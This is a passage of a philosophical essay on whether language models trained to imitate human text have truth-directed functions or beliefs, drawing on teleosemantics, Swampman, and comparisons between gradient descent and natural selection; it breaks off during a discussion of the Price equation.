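# Whether Systems Trained to Imitate Humans Have Truth-Directed Functions or Beliefs

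## Functions, beliefs and imitation training

Large language models are the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train a model only to predict the next word in passages from an enormous quantity of human writing. That writing contains many truths, but also mistakes, lies, myths and novels, and the training task does not distinguish the truths from the rest. A model gets as much credit for predicting the next word of a common error as for predicting the next word of an equally predictable fact.

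Trained models answer most ordinary questions correctly, and people readily say that a model "knows" or "believes" something. Whether they are literally right depends partly on what philosophers call functions. On one influential view, a belief is a state whose function is to be true, and a state gets its function from a history of selection, much as a heart does. If so, whether a language model has beliefs depends on what its training selected for, and training that rewards a model for reproducing truths and errors alike seems unlikely to produce states with that function. But it is also reasonable to suspect the opposite, because the best way to predict what millions of people write about the world might be to keep track of the world.

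### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Both happen at every beat, but pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a by-product. It is hard to explain this difference without assuming a designer who wanted blood to move.

In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed an account of functions that later writers have mostly tried to repair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Wright held that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. On this account, the heart's function is to pump rather than to thump, because hearts are there because they pump. But the account also counts some effects that are not functions. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. His grip lets the current through and persists because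 it does so, so Wright's account implies that the function of his grip is to conduct electricity. Wright conceded the case and amended the account.

Other philosophers dropped the first clause and required the "because" to involve a process of selection. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, identified a trait's proper function with the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gave a broader condition. Roughly, an item has the function F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F and it exists because they did F. This covers hearts, learned behaviours, customs, words and grammatical forms. Millikan also allows an item to have a derived function F, when the device that produced it has the function of bringing about F by making such items. A sentence that a language model prints might conceivably get a function in either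 way.

Copying may not be essential for something to gain a function. Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, counts differential retention as well as reproduction, so a thing can gain a function by outlasting its rivals. This matters for brain cells, which do not reproduce, and it will matter for the internal parts of a neural network.

All these are versions of the *selected-effect function*, which is the effect of a trait or state that explains, through a history of selection, why it exists or persists. Explaining a trait by its effect can seem to require backwards causation, since zebras must have stripes before the stripes can deter biting flies. In later work Garson answers that the stripes of earlier zebras deterred the flies, and that striped zebras left more descendants as a result.

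A historical account of functions also allows for malfunction. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function, because earlier hearts' pumping explains why it is there. According to Garson, a trait's history determines which function it has, and its present dispositions determine whether it can perform that function. Philosophers often call such functions "normative", but they usually mean only that something can fail to perform its function, which implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

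Another notion of function, the *causal-role function*, doesn't depend on history. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, objected to explaining why hearts are there by citing what they do. On Cummins's account, functions explain a capacity of some larger system. An assembly line can turn out a product because each station can do a simpler task, and a station's function is whichever task we cite in explaining how the line does this. In the same way, the heart functions as a pump relative to an explanation of how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and wastes. The heart's noise is a problem for this account, since the circulatory system also has a capacity to throb audibly, and the heart contributes to that. Cummins replied that such an analysis is hardly worth giving when the part's capacity is so similar to the whole's, and accepted that this is a matter of degree.

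Millikan accepted Cummins's account as a description of what a thing functions *as*, but objected that it cannot cover broken things. For Cummins, something that functions as a pump must be able to pump, so his account does not cover a can opener that cannot open cans. His account also gives clouds the function of making rain, relative to an explanation of the water cycle, although clouds have no purpose.

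The historical account also has an awkward consequence, which Millikan illustrates with a molecule-for-molecule double of a person, assembled by chance. The double's heart pumps, but pumping is not its function, because the heart isn't descended from earlier hearts. Millikan accepts this and compares the double to fool's gold, since it has the outward marks of purpose but no purpose. The same would be true of a network whose randomly generated weights happened to match a trained model's exactly. It would give the same answers, but nothing in it would have a selected-effect function. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to prefer the causal-role account.

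In a language model, a causal-role function of tracking truth is easier to establish than a selected-effect function. It would be enough to show that some component responds to whether a statement is true, and that this helps explain how the model answers questions. A selected-effect function also requires a claim about why training kept the component. That claim provides a standard the component can fail to meet, which a theory of belief needs because beliefs can be false.

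### Content, attitude and the aim of belief

Philosophers usually describe a belief by its content and its attitude. The *content* is what the belief represents, which determines when it is true. The *attitude* is the way the person holds that content. Someone can believe, hope or imagine that the bridge is open, and the content is the same each time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), philosophers use "belief" for every case of taking something to be so, including mundane ones such as believing that one has a head or that there is a mug on the desk.

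A state that has content can be wrong. A person who glimpses crumpled paper in the street may see it as a cat. This is a mistake only because her mental state represents cats, rather than cats-or-paper. Theories of content try to explain why a state has the content it does. One family of these theories, *teleosemantics*, explains what a state represents by the functions of the state or of the systems that produce and use it.

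Philosophers often say that belief "aims at truth", a phrase that comes from Bernard Williams (1973). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* traces how later philosophers interpreted it. Someone who believes that snow is black has made an error, while someone who only imagines it has not. Knowledge is tied to truth more tightly than belief, since beliefs can be false but nobody can know a falsehood. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) point out that believing, assuming and imagining all involve regarding something as true. They hold that to think of an attitude as belief is to think of it as regulated by truth, and to count it correct only if its content is true.

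Philosophers interpret the slogan that beliefs aim at truth in different ways, since beliefs do not literally aim at anything. Some attribute the aim to the believer, who accepts a proposition with the purpose of getting it right. Others say the aim is a function of the mental systems that form and revise beliefs, which can operate without anyone's intention. Still others treat "aim" as a metaphor for the norm that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. The functional reading is the most directly relevant to language models because it can apply to a system without first assuming that the system has purposes.

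The functional account also avoids a well-known objection, which applies only to conscious purposes. David Owens argued that if believing meant pursuing truth on purpose, it would resemble guessing. But a guesser can weigh being right against other goals and decide when to stop thinking and guess, and nobody decides to believe in that way. Wishful thinking is a harder problem for the account. Nishi Shah argued that if the pull towards truth is weak enough to let hope produce beliefs, it cannot explain why only evidence counts when a person deliberates about what to believe. A selected-effect theorist can explain how wishful beliefs are possible, since a trait can keep a function that it often fails to perform. But the theorist still needs some further explanation of why only evidence counts in deliberation, and Shah and Velleman look for one in a norm that comes with the concept of belief.

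A *truth-directed function* is one that a state or sentence fulfils only when it is true, or that consists in tracking what is true. Having such a function is different from being usually right. Millikan remarks that the typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate. Attracting mates is still its function, because its occasional successes explain why the display has survived. An example from Cummins can illustrate the reverse case. A stone fragment falls from a ruined building and lodges in a zodiac mosaic, where its shadow happens to mark the hours. Until the local people start telling the time by it, the shadow is reliably right but does not have the function of being right.

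A high score on a test of factual questions cannot by itself show that anything in a model has a truth-directed function. The model might score well because most of the text it learned to continue was accurate. Frequent errors would not show that the model lacks such a function, either.

### Tokens, weights and the next-token loss

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how language models process *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number called its *weight*. The network turns each token of a passage into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer based on the other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the numbers for "it" come to reflect "class". The values that the network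 computes along the way are its *activations*. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every passage, so anything like a standing store of information must be in the weights, and anything like a judgement about the current passage must be in the activations.

At the end the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. To learn, it compares the probabilities with what the human author actually wrote. The penalty at each step is the *next-token loss*:

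L = −log q(next token | context)

Here q is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 when q is 0.9, about 0.7 when q is 0.5, and about 4.6 when q is 0.01. Suppose a training passage contains a common mistake, "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and treat "Sydney" as one token. A model that gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.01, because it had put nearly everything on "Canberra", has a loss of about 4.6, compared with about 0.1 for a model that gave "Sydney" 0.9. Where another author has correctly written "Canberra", the first model has the lower loss, because the loss depends only on the probability given to the token in the text, whichever city is the capital.

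Training lowers the loss by *gradient descent*. The weights start out random. The training program runs the network on a batch of passages, averages the losses, and works out how steeply the average would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. It then subtracts η times this slope from each weight, which moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. The program repeats this with batch after batch from a collection of text that often runs to trillions of words, and configurations that help prediction build up while those that hurt it tend to disappear. Philosophers disagree about whether this process is enough like natural selection to give anything a function.

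Developers call this stage *pre-training*. It produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In *post-training*, developers train the model on chosen examples of requests and good responses, and then on people's rankings of its answers, to try to make it helpful, honest and harmless. They also use ratings from other models, and rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. When raters mark down falsehoods, truth has a more direct influence on the weights than it had through the next-token loss, but only where the raters can spot the falsehoods.

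Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system with this history merely predicts tokens and so cannot reason or believe. The inference ignores post-training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. Selected-effect theorists do think that what shaped a system matters, but its parts can have functions of their own. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and the heart's function is still to pump. A component of a language model might likewise be there because of some specific contribution it made to prediction. The dispute is over whether tracking truth was ever that contribution.

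### Three questions in one dispute

People who argue about whether language models "have beliefs" are often arguing about different questions. One is whether any of a model's inner states have truth conditions, meaning that some pattern of activations represents the world as being a certain way and so can be accurate or inaccurate. This is a fairly modest condition, and some marine bacteria might meet it. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and, in the northern hemisphere, guide them downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. Fred Dretske explained representation by the function of indicating something, and on his approach one might say that the magnets represent the direction of oxygen-poor water.

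Dretske did not credit the bacteria with beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reserved beliefs for creatures with an integrated set of representational systems that are acquired partly through associative learning and are ready to guide behaviour, and he thought that exactly where to draw the line was a matter of terminology. So whether a model's states are beliefs is a further question, which concerns attitude as well as content. A pattern of activations might represent Sydney as the capital of Australia as a supposition, or as part of what a particular author is about to claim.

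Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and react accordingly. If an alien named Rudolfo stepped out of a spacecraft, became a tax lawyer and followed football, it would seem natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever is or is not in his head. For a dispositionalist, a language model's training history matters only as evidence of how the model will behave. Arguments from selection, on either side, have force only for those who think that a believer's inner states and their origins matter.

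The remaining question is whether the sentences a model prints have the function of being true. Millikan lists indicative sentences among the kinds of thing that we sort by function, along with kidneys and can openers. Whether a language model has beliefs does not settle the question. A station departure board has no beliefs, but if it displays "The 9.15 is late" when the train is on time, passengers rightly call it wrong. A novelist has plenty of beliefs, but fills whole chapters with indicative sentences that nobody faults for being false.

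## How a history of selection can make a state a belief

A heart has a function but doesn't represent anything. So even if training gave functions to parts of a language model, a philosopher would still have to explain how a function can make an inner state represent something, and what would make that state a belief. Most work on this question concerns animals much simpler than people, and the standard example is a frog.

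### The frog and the pellet

When something small and dark moves across a frog's field of view, the frog's visual system produces a signal and the frog darts out its tongue. It usually catches a fly this way in a pond, but in a laboratory it will also snap at a small dark pellet rolled past it.

Whether the frog has made a mistake depends on what the signal represents. If it represents a fly, or food, the frog is wrong about the pellet. If it represents only that something small and dark is moving, the frog is right, even though the pellet isn't food.

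The simplest theory, that a signal represents whatever causes it, implies that a signal can never be wrong. Both flies and pellets cause the frog's signal, so its content would be "a fly or a pellet", and the frog would be right in both cases. Anything else that caused the signal would also become part of its content. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

Replacing causes with correlations doesn't help. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes, so she reaches to the left for things on her right. Her visual states still carry as much information about the positions of objects as anyone's do, so measuring that information will not reveal that she is seeing the room wrongly.

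Functions allow for error because a thing can fail to perform its function. If the signal's function is to occur when food is present, then it fails when a pellet sets it off. All teleosemantic theories use this idea, but they differ on which function determines a state's content.

### Learned indicators

Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. On his strict definition, a signal R indicates a condition C when, given certain background conditions,

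P(C | R) = 1

A doorbell indicates a visitor if, in that neighbourhood, it never rings without one. In an example from Dretske, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels start ringing them, so the ringing no longer indicates a visitor. Indication therefore cannot be false, but a doorbell can still have the function of indicating visitors when a squirrel rings it, and in that case it misrepresents.

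In an animal, learning can give a brain state its function. Suppose a young bird pecks at many things, and some state in its brain tends to occur when an insect is in front of it. Pecking during that state brings food, so reinforcement gives the state control over pecking. From then on, an insect can trigger a peck by producing the state, but only because the state indicated insects while the bird was learning. For Dretske, the state therefore represents that an insect is present.

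Buckner (2021) argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that this account cannot allow for both definite contents and realistic errors. If indication has to be perfect during learning, the bird's state must never have occurred then without an insect, but real learning involves many mistakes. If a looser correlation is enough, the state indicates "housefly", "fly", "prey" and "small, dark, moving speck", each to some degree. Each also correlates with the reward to some degree, so the history of reinforcement doesn't determine which one is the state's content.

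The frog is an even harder case for Dretske if its snapping is innate. He had already met the difficulty with magnetic bacteria. If someone uses a bar magnet to lead the bacteria up into water that kills them, their internal magnets misrepresent their surroundings if their function is to indicate oxygen-poor water, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north. In 1986 Dretske concluded that a creature's states have definite content only if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, because then there is no fixed list of cues that the state might represent instead. By that standard, the signal in a frog with one fixed way of detecting food has no definite content, so there is no fact about whether the pellet fools the frog. Dretske later seems to have dropped this general requirement, which would have ruled out error in any innate perceptual system.

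### What the tongue needs

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan holds that a representation always stands between a *producer*, which makes it, and a *consumer*, which responds to it, and that selection or learning has fitted the two to each other. Her theory doesn't require signals to be reliable. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water and nearby beavers dive for cover, the splashing beaver is the producer and the diving ones are the consumers. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that fires the tongue is the consumer.

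Millikan works out the content of the frog's signal from the function of its consumer, the tongue mechanism, which exists because it fed earlier frogs. For it to feed them, the signal had to correspond to food at the place and time of the signal. So the signal's content is that there is frog food there, and the signal is false when a pellet triggers it, even though nothing in the frog can detect nutritional value.

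Most signals belong to a system. In a honeybee's waggle dance, the direction and length of the run correspond to the direction and distance of nectar, and the other bees fly accordingly. Because one rule covers all the dances, even a dance that no bee has performed before has a definite content. Any theory for language models needs a similar rule, since most of the passages they process are new.

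Critics object that Millikan's theory makes the contents of signals too specific. An infected fly doesn't nourish a frog, and snapping at a fly beside a crow may do the frog more harm than good. If the frog's signal had to correspond to everything that made snapping worthwhile, its content would be something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of producing such a specific signal only if the light reaching the eye carried information about infections and crows, which it doesn't. This is reasonable, but it gives the system that produces the signal a larger role in fixing content than her early writings seemed to allow.

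David Papineau also starts with how representations are used. His example in the chapter *Teleosemantics* is the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which run into trees for the leopard call, look up for the eagle call and look down for the snake call. Each call is true when the response to it is the right one for survival. For creatures with beliefs and desires, Papineau starts with the desires. A desire's content is the effect for which selection or learning favoured it, such as getting food. A belief's content is, roughly, the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. When a hungry man goes to the fridge, the belief that sends him there is true if there is food in the fridge, because the food would make the trip succeed.

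This account needs refining, because the trip also depends on the man's beliefs about where he and the fridge are. Papineau therefore has to compare the different sets of beliefs in which one belief appears. The trip depends on gravity too, about which the man may have no belief, and philosophers have not agreed on how to handle that. For years Papineau doubted that the states of animals without separate beliefs and desires had definite contents. In 2016 he generalised the theory, so that a signal's content is whatever condition ensures that the behaviour it produces fulfils the system's specific function. On that version, the frog's signal presumably represents food. The change also matters for artificial systems, which might represent things without having desires.

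Nicholas Shea's theory fits such systems more easily, since it doesn't need a clean division into producers and consumers. It relies on what Shea calls *task functions*. A system has one when it produces an outcome robustly, and when the past results of doing so help to explain why it still does. "Robustly" means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only in response to temperature changes does not qualify, but one that also responds to light changes just about does. Those past results can stabilise the outcome through natural selection, through learning from feedback, or by helping the system itself survive. Shea also accepts functions that come from design.

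An inner state then represents a condition if it correlates with the condition or mirrors its structure, and the system exploits that relation to produce the outcome. Shea assigns contents similarly to Millikan and Papineau, so on his account the frog's signal would probably represent food or prey. Some critics think his requirements are so weak that systems can meet them without representing anything.

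### One history, several contents

On Neander's account, the frog does not make a mistake about the pellet. She began with the system that produces the signal and what she called its response functions. A visual system has the function of going into a certain state in response to red if selection favoured earlier visual systems for responding to red in that way. The state then represents that red is present. But selection can favour only a sensitivity that some ancestor had, and no frog's visual system has ever responded to nutritional value as such. Frogs responded to small, dark, moving things and did well because those things were often nutritious. So the signal represents something small, dark and moving, which the pellet is.

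Neander's theory still allows a frog to be wrong, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand, or even its own limbs. The theory also has to explain why the signal represents an object in front of the frog and not the light on its retina, which causes the signal more directly. Neander answers that the visual system responded to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

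The same history of frogs eating flies therefore gives the frog's signal the content "food" on one theory and "small, dark and moving" on another. Nicholas Agar combines the two into "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez prefers the natural kind that explains why those properties occur together, something like "a fly". This is the problem of *content indeterminacy*. One selection history can fit several descriptions of what was selected for, and the signal is true in different circumstances under each.

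Fodor argued that if flies and small, dark, moving things always coincide in a frog's pond, selection cannot favour snapping at one without favouring snapping at the other. The standard solution is that a trait is selected for only those effects that caused it to spread. Hearts have always thumped as they pumped, but they were selected for pumping because only the pumping kept animals alive. This solves only part of the problem, because it fails when several effects form a chain. In one of Neander's examples, an altered haemoglobin lets antelopes take up more oxygen, so they can move to higher ground, where richer summer pasture improves their health and their chances of breeding. All of these effects helped the trait to spread. Likewise, the frog's signal spread because it responded to small, dark things and because, by doing so, it got frogs fed.

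Paul Pietroski imagines a species called the kimu. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that is caused by red things and is pleasant to have, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. The brain state represents the absence of snorf on Millikan's theory and red on Neander's. Pietroski thinks Millikan's answer is absurd, because a kimu may never have seen a snorf and will walk into a crowd of them if someone plants a red flag there. Millikan accepts this consequence. She points out that nutritional value is invisible too, and that if a state could represent only what causes it, a tortoise could never think that there was food ahead.

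Artificial networks raise the same problem. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a program called SmartCredit, whose makers train it on millions of old cases until its outputs match the credit scores that human assessors gave. It gives a woman named Lucie a score of 550, and she asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The training history fits that description and fits equally well with the number being a prediction of what an assessor would have said. The correct score under the two descriptions differs wherever the assessors were prejudiced.

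Daniel Dennett saw no harm in leaving the content of the frog's signal indeterminate. Karl Bergman has more recently defended this indeterminacy, comparing it to vagueness and arguing that it need not spread to human beliefs. A truth-directed function can also tolerate some vagueness. But if a system's history does not determine whether its state means "this is so" or "people say that this is so", there is no fact about whether the state is wrong when people say something false.

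### Belief, supposition and failure

A state's content doesn't settle whether it is a belief. Someone standing beside a frozen lake may believe that the ice will hold, or may suppose that it will in order to work out how long the crossing would take. She may act on the belief by walking onto the ice, but she uses the supposition only in her calculation.

On a functional account, the belief and the supposition differ in what they are for. The mechanisms that use the belief move her legs, and they do their job in the normal way only when the ice will hold. The mechanisms that use the supposition work out its consequences, which they can do without malfunctioning even when the supposition is false. Desires differ from both because their function is to bring about what they represent. Millikan also allows for simple signals that both describe and direct, and the frog's signal might be one of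 them, with a content like "food there, so snap".

Cappelen and Dever appeal to functions of this kind to explain what it is for a network to apply a predicate such as "high risk" to someone, and discuss whether these functions also explain the network's commitment to the result. Finding a state with the right content, then, wouldn't be enough to show that a network has beliefs. The network would also have to use some representations to guide whatever it does next and reserve others for hypothetical or fictional purposes.

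Suppositions may also depend on beliefs for their content. On Millikan's and Papineau's theories, a representation's content comes from the conditions under which using it succeeds, but a supposition can be useful even when it is false. Its content must therefore presumably come from concepts that acquired theirs in beliefs and desires. Papineau could explain novel desires, such as a wish to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree, in much the same way. A system that only made suppositions would have no such concepts to give them content. Neander's theory avoids this result because a response function depends on what produces a state, not on what the system then does with it.

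Like mating displays, beliefs can fail often without losing their function, so they could have the function of being true even if most were false. Millikan's best-known example of this is sperm, which have the function of fertilising an egg although almost all of them fail to.

A signal could survive with a similar record. Suppose that each dive uses 1 unit of a beaver's energy and that each escape from a predator is worth 100 units. If only one splash in twenty responds to real danger, the beaver uses 20 units on twenty dives and gains 100. Selection could preserve the signal even though it is false 95 per cent of the time, and its content would still be danger, since only the true splashes did any good.

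Selected-effect theories of function require past successes. Natural selection could not have favoured hearts for pumping unless some hearts had pumped. Likewise, a state acquires the function of being true only if earlier states of its kind were sometimes true and their truth helped bring about whatever preserved them.

### Swampman and the copied network

Donald Davidson's Swampman (1987) is the best-known objection to making content depend on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson. Swampman could take Davidson's place without anyone noticing, and he would talk about philosophy just as Davidson did. But on the standard teleosemantic theories he has no thoughts about philosophy or anything else, just as Millikan's accidental double had a heart without a function. The paper *Teleosemantics and Swampman* mentions an informal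 survey in which philosophers who favour naturalistic theories gave this objection as their main reason for not accepting teleosemantics.

Neander tried to weaken the intuition. In nature, nothing as intricately organised as an eye exists without a history of selection, so people automatically infer that anything that looks designed has a function. That inference is reliable in nature but can fail in invented cases where something looks designed but has no such history. Dretske made a similar point by imagining that a storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a replica of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the fuel. Nobody made the gauge to measure anything, so it isn't broken, even though it seems to be.

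Millikan and Neander also argue that the intuition is false. In 1700 people could have imagined water that wasn't H₂O, though no such thing was possible, because water *is* H₂O. If having beliefs is likewise a matter of having a certain history, then a Swampman could exist but could not have beliefs. Papineau concedes that Swampman might have beliefs, but replies that teleosemantics is a theory of what beliefs are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that a theory meant to reduce belief to selected functions cannot admit that there might be beliefs without such functions.

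Consciousness makes the objection harder to answer. If Swampman's brain gives him a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that already looks like a representation. A teleosemanticist has to deny either that he has the sensation or that it represents anything. This problem arises for a language model only if one thinks the model is conscious.

Swampman's counterpart among language models is a network whose random weights happen to match a trained model's. No test of outputs or activations could tell the two apart, but on Millikan's and Neander's view, only the trained model could have states that are true or false. Papineau can again reply that the random network is merely possible, and such a match is indeed extremely unlikely. Even for a fairly small model, with a billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of getting every bit right at random is 1 in 2^16,000,000,000,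 where the denominator has about 4.8 billion digits.

Shea takes a position in between. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), Shea accepts that a new Swampman has no settled contents at first, but holds that Swampman can acquire them by dealing with his surroundings and learning from feedback. The chance-made network could do the same if someone trained it further. If it only answered questions with its weights fixed, feedback would not change it. Its owner might still give it another sort of function. *Millikan’s teleosemantic machinery* gives the example of a screwdriver that acquires the function of driving a particular screw from its user's intention. But an owner's intention to get answers would give a function to the program as a whole, and would not determine what any of its activations represent.

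A plain copy of a trained model differs from Swampman, although it may be just as new. Davidson's story works only because no one copied Swampman from Davidson. The copied file contains its numbers because the original file contained them, and the original contained them because of its training. Millikan's definition explicitly allows a function to pass to "a copy, or a copy of a copy". This matters for whether language models have functions, because the models people use are copies that companies load onto many machines.

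### Errors still to come

Buckner proposes that what a representation is about depends on its future rather than its history. On this theory, it is about whatever it comes to track more closely as the system learns from its failed predictions.

Buckner's theory is meant to settle disputes such as whether chimpanzees represent what others can see. In one experiment, a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee faced each other across an enclosure containing food, some of it hidden from the dominant animal by a barrier. The subordinates more often went for the hidden food. Some researchers conclude that a subordinate represents what its rival can *see*. Others say it represents only the rival's line of gaze, and they still disagree after two decades of further experiments. On Buckner's approach, the decisive evidence would be how the animal revises its representation after an error. If its errors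 led it to use other cues to what a rival can see, that would favour "seeing", even if it had previously relied only on gaze.

Buckner illustrates the process with Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus, a network that predicts its next input, compares the prediction with what arrives, and adjusts its connections to make similar errors less likely. Buckner chose a *self-supervised* network in order to have a system that can detect its own mistakes. In supervised learning, a programmer supplies the right answers and so has already decided what counts as a mistake. For animals that learn as inflexibly as frogs, Buckner finds modest, appearance-like contents more promising. With such contents, a frog that snaps at a pellet would not be making a mistake.

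Pre-training is self-supervised in one respect, because the next token of the text provides the correction. But a model's weights stop changing when training ends, so any forward-looking contents it has afterwards would have to rest on the corrections that further training *would* make. Whether these are the model's own corrections is also debatable, since a separate program computes the loss and adjusts the weights. On this theory, the trained network and its chance-made twin have the same contents, because the same further training would change them in the same way. But if correcting errors improves a state's contact with two things at once, such as the facts and what people write about them, future corrections may leave its content as indeterminate as past selection does.

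### What a learned system must supply

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that teleosemantics and its rivals cannot explain how representation begins, because they all assume a system already set up to represent things. Dretske's theory, for example, does need a system in which an indicator can take control of behaviour, but that requirement is only causal. A tongue mechanism can respond to a signal without already representing anything.

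The theories differ too much to yield a single definition of truth-directed belief, but they do suggest looking for something other than a low error rate in a system that has learned.

1. Some state inside the system varies with how things are in the world.
2. Other parts of the system use the state, so that changing it would change what the system does. As Baker and colleagues point out, a state can carry relevant information in an easily usable form and still go unused.
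3. What earlier states of that kind did helps to explain why the state, or the mechanism that produces it, is there now. Training must therefore amount to selection, or to something close enough to it. Buckner would accept a capacity for future correction instead.
4. The earlier states succeeded because they were true, and not merely because they matched something that often goes with truth, such as what people write.
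5. There is a fact, at least roughly, about when the state would be false. Wu asks in addition that the failure count as one within the system's own organisation, and Buckner that the system be able to detect it. Millikan asks for neither, and her frog may never find out about the pellet.
6. The system uses the state as a guide to how things actually are. A state that serves only to work out what would follow from an assumption, or what a character in a story would say, is not a belief, however accurate it is.

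## Whether gradient descent gives functions as natural selection does

Training repeatedly adjusts the weights of a single network, without anything dying or reproducing. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call this a form of artificial selection and argue that it gives functions to configurations of weights. A sceptic can reply that many processes improve things without selecting anything. A selected-effect function requires a particular kind of history, so resolving the dispute depends on the details of how training works.

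### One weight, improved in two ways

Suppose a network has a single weight, θ, and its loss is (θ − 3)². The loss is lowest at θ = 3, but training starts at θ = 0, where the loss is 9.

One way to train the network is to try random changes. The program adds a small random number to θ, measures the loss again, and undoes the change if the loss has risen. If the random numbers come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01, about half of them lower θ, and the program undoes those changes. The rest raise θ by about 0.008 on average, so the average gain per attempt is about 0.004, and θ takes about 150 attempts to reach 0.6.

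Gradient descent moves θ from 0 to 0.6 in one step, without trying any other values first. At θ = 0, the slope of the loss is 2 × (0 − 3) = −6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program subtracts 0.1 × (−6) from θ, so θ becomes 0.6 and the loss falls to 5.76.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that the two methods are closely related. If the random changes are small enough, keeping and dropping them amounts to gradient descent with some random noise. Under the strict rule above, the weights drift downhill at a speed that doesn't depend on how steep the slope is. Whitelam and colleagues also considered a more lenient rule, under which a change that raises the loss by ΔL still survives with probability e^(−βΔL). The average movement is then proportional to the slope:

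average change in θ per attempt = −(βσ²/2) × slope

Here σ is the standard deviation of the random changes, and a larger β makes the rule stricter. This is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

The team also trained small networks to reproduce a sine wave. In a network with 7,489 weights, the weights produced by random changes, averaged over many runs, were almost the same as those produced by gradient descent. Individual runs deviated to either side of the gradient-descent path, and the average no longer matched that path when the random changes were too large.

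Even if random trial gives functions, it doesn't follow that gradient descent does. On a historical theory, networks with identical weights can differ in their functions, as in the Swampman case. The random-trial program keeps a change because the changed network has just done better than the old one. Gradient descent, by contrast, moves θ to 0.6 without having tried 0.6, relying on a calculation of what a slight increase would do. The success at 0.6 therefore comes after the change it is supposed to explain.

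### Credit, copies and targets

Natural selection assigns credit crudely. An animal lives or dies with all its genes, so a slightly harmful gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one. Biologists call this hitchhiking. Training a network by keeping random changes that lower the loss has the same problem. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, both at 0, and its loss is (a − 3)² + (b + 1)², which equals 10. A random change adds 0.5 to a and 0.2 to b. The loss falls to 7.69, so the whole change is kept, although b has moved away from its best value of −1.

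Gradient descent calculates a separate slope for each weight. Here the slopes are −6 for a and 2 for b, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the program raises a to 0.6 and lowers b to −0.2. This helps the case for functions because b's own effect on the loss, rather than the success of the whole network, explains why b changed. In a real network, though, each slope depends on the current values of the other weights, so it doesn't measure the effect a weight would have if those values were different.

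Copying is harder to find in gradient descent. A trait spreads under natural selection by leaving more copies than its rivals, and no state of the weights does this, although one could call each state a copy of the last because the training program overwrites the old weights with nearly identical ones. Millikan's notion of a derived function might avoid this problem. Developers wrote the training program to lower the loss by changing weights. If that is the program's function, the configurations it produces could inherit the function of lowering the loss, and even a circuit (a group of connected units that does a particular job) formed in the final update could have it. This leaves open how a circuit is supposed to lower the loss, for example by keeping track of capital cities or by reproducing common phrases.

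Gradient descent and natural selection also differ in whether anything specifies a target. Frank (2025) points out in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* that the rules that determine which organisms succeed are hidden from a biological population, while most learning algorithms start from a known measure of performance. In that respect a developer resembles a dog breeder. But the next-token loss specifies only how to score a prediction. The training program doesn't mention grammar or geography, and the developers don't need to know which regularities in the text will lower the loss, just as a breeder can select for fast dogs without knowing anything about tendons. An explicit target for the whole network therefore doesn't settle what its parts are for.

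### What the Price equation counts as selection

Evolutionary biologists have a standard way of measuring how much of a change is due to selection. The Price equation divides the change in a population's average into two parts. Frank writes it as

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

where θ̄ is the average value of a trait θ, and w is each member's relative fitness, scaled to average 1. The first term, the covariance of fitness with the trait, is the change due to some members leaving more successors than others. The second is the fitness-weighted average of the changes in the trait itself, for example through mutation.

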